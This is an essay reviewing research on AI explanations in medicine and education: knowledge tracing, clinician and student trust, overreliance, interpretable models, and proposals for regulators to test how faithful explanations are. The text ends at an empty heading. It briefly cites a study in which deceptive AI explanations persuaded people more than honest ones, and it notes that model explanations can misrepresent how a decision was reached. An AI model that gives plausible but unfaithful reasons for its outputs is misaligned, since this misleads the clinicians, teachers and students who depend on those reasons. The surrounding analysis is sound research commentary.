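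Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed roughly a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It stopped using its detector in March 2025.

When a detector flags a student's work as AI-written, her best defence is often her own record of writing it. A document's version history may show paragraphs growing and changing over several days, and notes or early drafts can support it. A teacher can also ask her to explain her argument in person. This evidence is not conclusive, since someone can retype a chatbot's answer slowly, but both sides can examine it. Universities that might accuse students on the basis of a detector should therefore tell them in advance to keep their drafts.

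### Which learner models can students inspect?

Education has its own tradition of interpretable models. Tutoring software needs to estimate what a student knows to choose the next exercise. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge tracing as following how a learner's knowledge changes. Corbett and Anderson introduced the classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in the 1990s.

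For each skill, the model keeps one number, k, the probability that the student has learned it. It also uses the probability g that a student without the skill guesses correctly, the probability s that a student with the skill slips and answers wrongly, and the probability t of learning the skill during one exercise. After a correct answer, the model first revises its estimate:

k′ = k(1 − s) / [k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g]

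It then allows for what the student may have learned from the exercise:

new k = k′ + (1 − k′)t

Suppose a student is practising adding fractions, with k = 0.40, g = 0.20, s = 0.10 and t = 0.15. She answers correctly, so k′ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 0.22. The software might move her on when the estimate reaches 0.95.

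A teacher can check every step with a calculator, and a list of the student's answers is a nearly complete trace. But a readable model can still be wrong about the student. Suppose that in one version of the model, half the class knows the skill at the start, and students who don't know it have a 10% chance of guessing correctly. In another version, only a fifth know it and the chance of guessing correctly is 40%. If students who know the skill have a 10% chance of slipping and answering wrongly, both versions predict that half the class will answer the first question correctly. If the chance of learning is also the same, they predict the same class average on every later question. Individual students' sequences of answers can help to tell the versions apart, but only with enough data. Until then, the explanation "she has probably learned this" rests partly on an assumption about guessing.

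Neural networks for knowledge tracing appeared in 2015 and seemed much more accurate than the classic model. A year later, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer found that a few additions to the classic model, such as allowing for forgetting, made it nearly as accurate as the neural network. A school should therefore ask for a comparison with a good interpretable model before it accepts an opaque one.

An open learner model shows students these estimates, often as a bar for each skill that fills up as they practise. Some versions also let students challenge the estimates. In Mr Collins, an experimental language tutor from the 1990s, the student and the software each rated how well the student knew a grammar rule. If the ratings differed, the student could ask for the evidence, argue her case or take a short test to change the software's estimate.

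For the student practising fractions, this puts an explanation, a record and an appeal on one screen. She can see that the estimate fell after two wrong answers, reply that she misread the questions, and try three more. A wrong estimate leads to little more than a few unnecessary exercises. An exam board could not settle a disputed final mark this way without giving every other candidate the same chance to answer more questions.

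## How do explanations change what people decide?

Laws and guidelines call for explanations partly to help doctors and teachers notice when an AI system is wrong. In most of the clinical experiments, the system's advice changed decisions substantially, but adding an explanation made little further difference. Explanations helped more when they gave people a quick way to check the answer.

### Why can trust rise while accuracy falls?

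Researchers who study explanations measure at least four outcomes: satisfaction (how much people like an explanation), trust (their belief that the system will help them), understanding (their ability to predict what the system will do or when it will fail), and the accuracy of the decisions they make with the system's help. They often treat success on one as success on all. In a study by Afolabi and colleagues, for example, lay people rated chatbots' medical answers and reported their trust, but made no decisions that could be checked for accuracy.

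Suppose doctors make a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients, with advice from a system that is correct for 80 of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 10 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Trust, out of 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Correct predictions of the system's advice on new patients | 60% | 60% |
| Right advice the doctors accepted | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
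| Wrong advice the doctors accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 80 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The explanations led the doctors to accept four more pieces of good advice and eight more pieces of bad advice. Accepting a system's wrong output when one could have done better alone is called overreliance. A supplier who surveyed only satisfaction and trust would miss it and report that the explanations were a great success.

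The result also depends on how accurate the system is. If the doctors accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, but the system was right about 95 patients in 100, the explanations would raise their accuracy from about 84% to 86.5%, even though the doctors would still be worse at spotting errors than without them. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it has only made people more likely to accept the system's advice.

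Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more, because they could ask it questions privately and at any hour. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Better explanations would do little to change reliance that comes from privacy and availability.

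### Do explanations help clinicians notice bad advice?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how explanations affect diagnosis among 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

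According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
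|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points, and the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of them. The confidence interval for that gain runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect, and even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up the loss.

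This result is discouraging because the heatmaps did contain a clue, the colour over the bones. To use it, a clinician would have had to work out that the model was treating bone density as a sign of age, and then decide how far to discount its prediction. Jabbour argued that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A sentence such as "this prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better than a heatmap, but the experiment didn't test that.

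A smaller experiment also found that most of the benefit came from the prediction. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

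In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten British clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. They assessed 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second fall could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. Averages like these can hide large differences between clinicians.

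One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, but clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve. The explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates without significantly changing their trust in the model. By the end, the clinicians were less comfortable with the idea of using such software at work than at the start.

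Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician followed the model on an image where it was more accurate than the clinician, or ignored it where it was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, clinicians were about twice as likely to ignore the model when its estimate was better as to follow it when its estimate was worse. Designers who worry only about overreliance could miss this underreliance.

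*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of them. One of those 11 varied whether the AI's advice was correct, and found that clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But the review also links overreliance to explanations that people find highly reassuring.

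### What happened when sleep experts trusted the system more than themselves?

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) worked with eight professionals who mark arousals (brief interruptions of sleep) on overnight recordings. In some sessions, software suggested where the arousals were. In others, it also showed its confidence and a feature attribution for signals such as pulse and breathing.

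The scorers rated their trust in the explained system at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for their own unaided work and 7.3 for the unexplained system. They gave the explanations 8.5 for plausibility.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret because experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal. Kraft and colleagues first measured accuracy against a consensus of the human scorers. When the scorers used AI to check work they had finished, they found 84% of the arousals instead of 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. Their F1 score, which combines the two measures and has a maximum of 1, stayed at 0.57. These figures pool the sessions with and without explanations.

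Explanations looked more helpful when the scorers' work was compared with the hospital's original records, which supplied the model's training data. During these checks, scorers averaged 90% of the model's own F1 score with explanations and 69% without, which the researchers report as a 30% improvement. But the two conditions used different patients, and the model did worse on the patient in the explained session, so its score was easier to approach. The scorers' F1 scores were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, an improvement of about 13%. Explained sessions also took roughly twice as long.

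One scorer said the system had marked arousals "95% correctly", but only 35% of its marks were correct by the consensus standard and 62% by the hospital's records. The scorer added so many of the suggested events that their own false marks rose from 156 to 236. Kraft and colleagues describe this as misplaced trust. The explanations may not have caused it, because the same scorer finished a session without explanations in five minutes by looking only at the moments the software had flagged.

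### Do a language model's reasons improve diagnosis?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in different formats.

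| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

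The step-by-step format did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors identify errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning looks protective only in comparison with the ranked list, whose five options may have discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

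Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. But it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The radiologists also seemed to judge GPT-4 mostly by its diagnosis and paid little attention to errors in its reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94% if the explanation was wrong. They rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the differences in accuracy.

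### What have experiments in education found?

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (January 2026), Orgill, Rice and colleagues reported an experiment with 155 students on an introductory programming course. The students described pieces of code in plain English, and GPT-4 graded their answers and gave feedback. A random 81 of them also read that staff had tested the grader on real students' answers, that it was about as accurate as a human grader, and that it judged overall meaning rather than looking for keywords. This group took a quiz on these points and saw the grader's accuracy for each question.

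On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grading's accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the others. Both groups had the same grader, so the difference was in what students believed about its accuracy. Satisfaction and willingness to let the grader mark an exam did not differ significantly. The accuracy rating was the only clear difference among the nine survey answers the researchers compared, and it could be due to chance. If the answers were independent and the information had no effect, the chance of at least one such difference would still be more than one in three.

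This experiment tested transparency, because the added information described the grader in general rather than explaining particular grades. That information included claims about how the model works. Orgill and colleagues tested the grader's accuracy but don't describe testing whether it ignored keywords, and one student complained of losing marks for a single missing word. They also cite an earlier experiment in which students learned less when a grader wrongly marked their answers as correct, because they seldom suspected a mistake in their favour.

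In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 members of the public to predict which university students would drop out, supposedly so that the university could offer them help. Participants made a first prediction from each student's grades and background, then saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and predicted again. Their average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%. That average includes people who saw no explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped.

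The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Of those who received it, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

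Teachers know their students and might read more carefully. But if they behave similarly, they will mostly read explanations for warnings that surprise them. When a teacher wrongly believes that a quiet student is doing fine and the model predicts the same, the teacher would usually not read the explanation that might have corrected the mistake.

### Why would an explanation reassure people who haven't checked it?

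One proposed mechanism is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier experiments in which people and AI were about equally accurate. In those experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong.

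A 1978 experiment suggests that a reason may not need content to persuade people. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had people ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. For a small request, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the person said only that they had to make copies. For a larger request, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes the theory behind this result, that people consider an explanation's content carefully only when something prompts them to. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that similarly empty explanations from software could produce about as much trust as real ones.

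Meaningless explanations don't always reassure people, however. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with explanations that were either faithful to the classifier or random. Explanations never increased the trust people reported. With the 76% classifier, people followed the system most when the explanations were faithful and mistrusted it most when they were random. No explanation made them trust the 3% classifier.

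The random explanations were unfaithful and probably also looked strange. People may find sensible-sounding explanations harder to reject. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites evidence that plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially when they know little about the subject. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), the misleading systems were more persuasive than the honest ones.

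Explanations can also reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports an experiment with software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals. People trusted the software less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex. Explanations of why the software chose one action instead of another produced more trust than the full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review which found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it.

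### When do explanations reduce overreliance?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem alone, people may reasonably skip both. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

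In some conditions, the explanation was a highlighted path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares on each side. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce overreliance in medium mazes, because people had to trace every step themselves. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

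A simplified version of the theory is that people check when

p × L > c

Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when it takes less time than people would lose, on average, by accepting the answer unchecked. Suppose someone using an AI to solve a maze thinks it is wrong one time in five, and a mistake would lose them ten minutes. Accepting the answer unchecked then loses them two minutes on average. In a large maze, checking takes five minutes without an explanation, so they accept the answer. Highlighting the path cuts the check to one minute, which makes it worthwhile. In a small maze, checking takes only thirty seconds even without the highlighted path, so they would check either way.

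An explanation can reduce overreliance by making errors quicker to find, but under the same rule it can also increase overreliance by making errors seem less likely. If the explanation also makes the AI look competent, the person might lower their estimate of p from one in five to one in twenty. They would then expect to lose only thirty seconds on average by accepting the answer, so even a one-minute check would no longer seem worthwhile.

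This explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. A path through a maze is close to a proof, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. But a clinician who perfectly understands a heatmap of an X-ray still has to diagnose the patient. The reader also needs enough knowledge to recognise an error and a reason to look for one.

By this standard, the links from a draft medical note to the recorded conversation are good explanations. The line "main factors: lactate, blood pressure, pulse" beside the sepsis score is less useful, because the doctor can quickly confirm that the lactate is high but not that the patient has sepsis. The comment on the student's essay is worse still, because a teacher can confirm the comment without checking the mark.

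Designers can also force people to think, such as by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose the software its staff liked most might choose one that works less well.

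### How much of this evidence concerns faithful explanations?

Most experiments on how explanations affect decisions tested how people respond to something that looks like an explanation, without measuring whether it reflected what the model had computed.

| Experiment | Where the explanations came from | What connects them to a model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmaps | Some highlighted features that matched the deliberate bias |
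| Nicolson and colleagues | Comparisons with training images | The model makes such comparisons to reach its estimate |
| Kraft and colleagues | Feature attributions | A standard attribution method; the scorers judged only plausibility |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4's written reasons | The same model wrote the reasons and the diagnosis |
| Spillner and colleagues | Scores for each fact about a student | SHAP in one round; in the other, the researchers chose the answers and worked backwards |
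| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Paths or directions through a maze | Nothing, because the researchers simulated the AI |

Faithful explanations may therefore still be useful despite the disappointing clinical results, and the better results with step-by-step reasoning could have occurred even if GPT-4's reasons were unfaithful. Spitzer and colleagues warn that a model's explanations can misrepresent how it reached its decision. Faithfulness isn't needed in the maze experiments, because a path that avoids the walls proves the answer correct however the AI found it.

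Jabbour's experiment comes closest to testing how a faithful explanation of a faulty model affects decisions. Clinicians made nearly as many mistakes with the explanations as without them. Even a faithful explanation can fail to help because the reader doesn't see what it implies.

A better experiment would keep the AI's advice the same and vary only the faithfulness of the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to do this. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the reasons for an insulin dose and asked clinicians to decide as usual. Shuffled reasons may look odd, though, so the false explanations should be as plausible as the true ones.

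The exam board could run such a test with its essay marker. It would give every examiner the same essay and the same proposed mark of 17, then tell half of them that the second paragraph lacks evidence and the other half that the model marks almost entirely by length. The board would then count how many in each group decided to re-mark the essay.

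## Should high-stakes AI be required to explain itself?

Explanations often fail to help people catch an AI system's errors, and many misdescribe how the system works. A student who loses a university place, or a family with a relative in intensive care, may still deserve a reason. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, ask whether explainability is worth pursuing in medicine and, if so, how far. Some researchers would allow only models that people can understand. Others would require proof that a model works instead of explanations. Still others would require explanations out of respect for the people affected. A fourth option is to require explanations and make suppliers test them.

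### Should hospitals and schools use only interpretable models?

The best-known case for readable models comes from a 1990s project in which American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a less accurate model made of readable rules had learned, alarmingly, that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

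Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they couldn't know what else needed correcting, so they chose a simpler model.

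Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model. It calculates the risk of death, p, by adding up separate terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve a doctor can look at. A few other terms cover pairs of features, such as age and breathing rate. The model scored an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

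The model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the old rules hadn't covered chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s had known about those problems.

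Experts can edit such a model directly. Suppose a patient's terms add up to −2.0, which means a 12% risk of death, and −0.5 of that comes from asthma. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the total becomes −1.5 and the risk rises to 18%.

Critics reply that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who gets that care. Anyone who thought hard about the data could have noticed the problem, but the researchers noticed it because they could read the rule. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed it, since the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care.

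*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. A separate explanation can never match the model perfectly, she argues, because a perfect match would be the model itself. She also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple.

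One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate in one Florida county. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Newer comparisons support Rudin most strongly for data in tables, such as vital signs or grades. In 2025 Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But that year Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a large neural network that beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to about 10,000 rows, so the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models may be reopening.

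For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, for example a bird's throat with the throat of a known sparrow. The comparison determines the answer, but an opaque network still calculates how similar the two throats are. Interpretable models can also be less accurate. In 2024 a team that included Rudin built AsymMirai, which predicts breast cancer from differences between the left and right breast. Its AUC for cancer within five years was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for the opaque model it was based on.

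Text is harder still. The readable program that OncoFlow's developers tried could not handle the ways doctors describe tumours. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) reports text classifiers that are nearly as accurate as standard models. They score a passage on named concepts and add up the scores, but here too an opaque network assigns those scores.

Rudin made two proposals for regulators. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes uses if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require suppliers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems right for the sepsis model, because a hospital might well give up 0.01 of AUC for a model it can read and correct, but not 0.05. Someone other than the supplier should build the comparison model, since a company selling an opaque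 model has little reason to make the alternative good.

### Is proof of performance enough?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think developers should have to validate medical AI thoroughly in many different populations, but should not have to make it explain individual results. In a passage that Mayo (2022) quotes in *The AI/ML Wars*, they point out that scientists still disagree about how paracetamol works but know from many randomised trials that it is safe and effective. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

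Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar case in *Science* in 2021. They warned that adding explanations to an opaque model produces "ersatz understanding", in which users wrongly believe they know how the model works. They would prefer regulators to require clinical trials of how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, at least for riskier devices.

Medical history offers some evidence that a plausible explanation for a treatment doesn't remove the need to test it. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well for many patients.

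MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, tested AI in breast screening without anyone having to explain how the network recognises a tumour. Researchers randomly assigned the women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. In results from 2025, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. In 2026 the researchers reported that cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

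Such evidence is about averages, so it is little help to someone the system has misjudged. If a model is right about 95 patients in 100, the other five can't tell from that figure that they are the exceptions. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses a patient with breast cancer for whom an opaque system ranks the removal of both breasts as the best treatment. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above a less drastic one. Holm argues that they then can't properly decide together, because the right choice also depends on what the patient values.

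Defenders of validation can answer that drugs fail some patients too, and that an unfaithful explanation wouldn't help this woman either. She might gain more from results for patients like her, an estimate of how uncertain this prediction is, and a second opinion from a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's ranking. In many cases, these would be better than a list of factors.

The comparison with drugs has weaknesses, though. A doctor can usually see whether a drug is working and stop it if it isn't, while a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed until much later. A drug also stays the same from one hospital to the next, unlike Epic's sepsis model, which needs different alarm thresholds in different places. And few AI devices have been tested in a trial like MASAI.

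Some critics have called the preference for a readable but less accurate model a "lethal prejudice", because patients could die from the extra errors. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that patients benefit only if clinicians use the output well. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of 100 cases but doctors act on only half of its warnings, so 45 patients benefit. A readable model that detects 80 cases would help 60 patients if doctors acted on three-quarters of its warnings. A trial could measure whether doctors behave this way.

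In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Validation is a weaker substitute for explanation in education than in healthcare. Babic and colleagues focused their argument on healthcare partly because it has established ways to show that a product is reliable without explaining it. Education has no equivalent of the FDA to test AI essay markers before schools buy them, and when good examiners disagree about an essay, a trial can't easily establish its "true" mark.

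### Do people deserve reasons as a matter of respect?

Kieser and colleagues argue that people's autonomy depends on understanding decisions made about them, especially in exams and admissions. An exam board that tells a student only that its system is 95% accurate expects her to accept her mark without giving her a way to dispute it. On this view, she should get reasons for her mark even if they don't make anyone's decisions more accurate.

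Babic and colleagues accept part of this argument. They imagine a system that uses predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model in this case, even if it were less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules that people can know in advance. University places are also limited, so the same reasoning seems to apply to admissions.

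In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to give reasons for a decision without revealing how the model works. They hoped these explanations would help people understand the decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

"With two more marks you would have passed" is true and easy to understand, but only restates the pass mark. "With 200 more words you would have got 21" is much more useful to our student. She could appeal on the grounds that padding would have raised her mark, because no marking scheme rewards it.

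People may need different counterfactuals to contest a decision than to do better next time. Suppose software finds that a rejected applicant would have got in with a better maths grade, or with a different postcode. A university that wants to give helpful advice will mention the maths grade, because the applicant can improve it. But the postcode could be evidence of discrimination. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, institutions must also test the features that shouldn't matter and disclose any that affected the decision.

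Rudin also objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person, since one borrower might find it easier to pay off a debt and another to earn more. Babic and colleagues suggest letting people ask for the model's output with different inputs, so the applicant could try another postcode herself. Institutions may fear that people will learn to game the system, but Rudin points out that a system people can easily game was probably badly designed. For example, if padding an answer raises its mark, the exam board should fix the marking system.

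An institution might try to avoid these problems by giving its own reasons for a decision. For example, an examiner could justify the 17 by the marking scheme and never mention the model. If she marked the essay before seeing the model's mark, her reasons are the real ones, and the student can contest them like any others. If she saw the 17 first and then looked for ways to justify it, her reasons are another post hoc explanation. The board can tell the difference if its software makes examiners enter a mark before it shows them the model's.

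Even an independent examiner can't detect a bias against one school by re-marking a single essay. To find such a bias, students would need the board to publish comparisons across schools or give an outside body access to the records.

A student can have a different examiner mark her essay again, but a second run of the same model is likely to repeat the same bias. One model may also mark every essay in the country, so its faults would affect more students than any one examiner's. These differences weaken the sceptics' argument that people also rationalise their decisions, and that examiners are not required to show how their brains reached a mark.

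The duty to explain shouldn't cover every use of AI. Kieser and colleagues want the AI Act to distinguish more finely between uses in education, because they fear that paperwork will discourage harmless tools such as adaptive practice software. If such software gives a student an exercise that is too easy, the student can move on to the next one.

### Could a regulator require faithful explanations?

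*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, warns that many explanation methods add uncertainty because they are unstable and match the model poorly. One remedy is to require suppliers to test how faithfully their explanations reflect the model and report the results, as they already do for accuracy. The regulator would then have to choose a test and a passing score.

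Rudin shows that the simplest measure of a simplified explanatory model, how often it gives the same output as the original, is inadequate. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the reader doesn't know which. Worse, they can agree for different reasons. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and past convictions, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanatory model that uses race might reproduce most of these predictions, and a defendant would then read that his race was the reason, although the original model never used it.

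Ablation tests, hint tests and prediction tests come closer, but they can give different results for the same model. If the law required explanations to be "80% faithful" without naming a test, suppliers would pick whichever test they passed. A more workable rule would match the test to the claim shown on the screen. The requirements in this table are suggestions, not existing law.

| Claim | Test | Possible requirement |
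|---|---|---|
| "With lactate below 2.4, there would have been no alert" | Run the model with lower values | True in every run, checked before the claim appears |
| "These two findings guarantee the result" | Prove that no values of the other inputs could change it | A valid proof |
| "Main factor: lactate" | Replace lactate, then each other input, with the stated reference value | No other single input has a larger effect |
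| "You lost marks because the argument lacks evidence" | Add something known to change the mark, such as padding, and see whether the comment mentions it | Omitted in fewer than 5% of cases |

Software can check each counterfactual and each guarantee individually, so neither needs a statistical threshold. Sonna and Grastien's abductive explanations provide the guarantee by design. To test a "main factor" claim, the supplier should also replace closely related inputs together, in case one substitutes for another.

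For tests of written reasons, the regulator would have to specify the number of cases as well as the threshold. If a supplier tests 300 cases and finds 15 omissions, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. With no omissions in 300 cases, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. It should therefore apply the threshold to the highest plausible rate.

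An independent laboratory should choose what to add and keep it secret. Otherwise a supplier could train its model to mention only padding. Mayo similarly argues that if a bias audit had no chance of finding bias, its failure to find any is not evidence that the model is fair.

The blog post *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) raises a more basic objection. It argues that researchers can guarantee that explanation methods work in simple settings, where people hardly need them, but not for large neural networks with complex data. If so, many products would fail a requirement to explain their outputs.

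A supplier that failed could keep selling the product but would have to stop presenting its comments as reasons. The essay marker could print "Advice for your next essay. This is not how the software chose your mark", and the board would have to get reasons from an examiner. This would cost money, and the 5% threshold is a judgement that no experiment has yet tested. But the requirement would stop suppliers from selling plausible comments as explanations, which the current rules hardly prevent.

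### Can a short explanation still be true?

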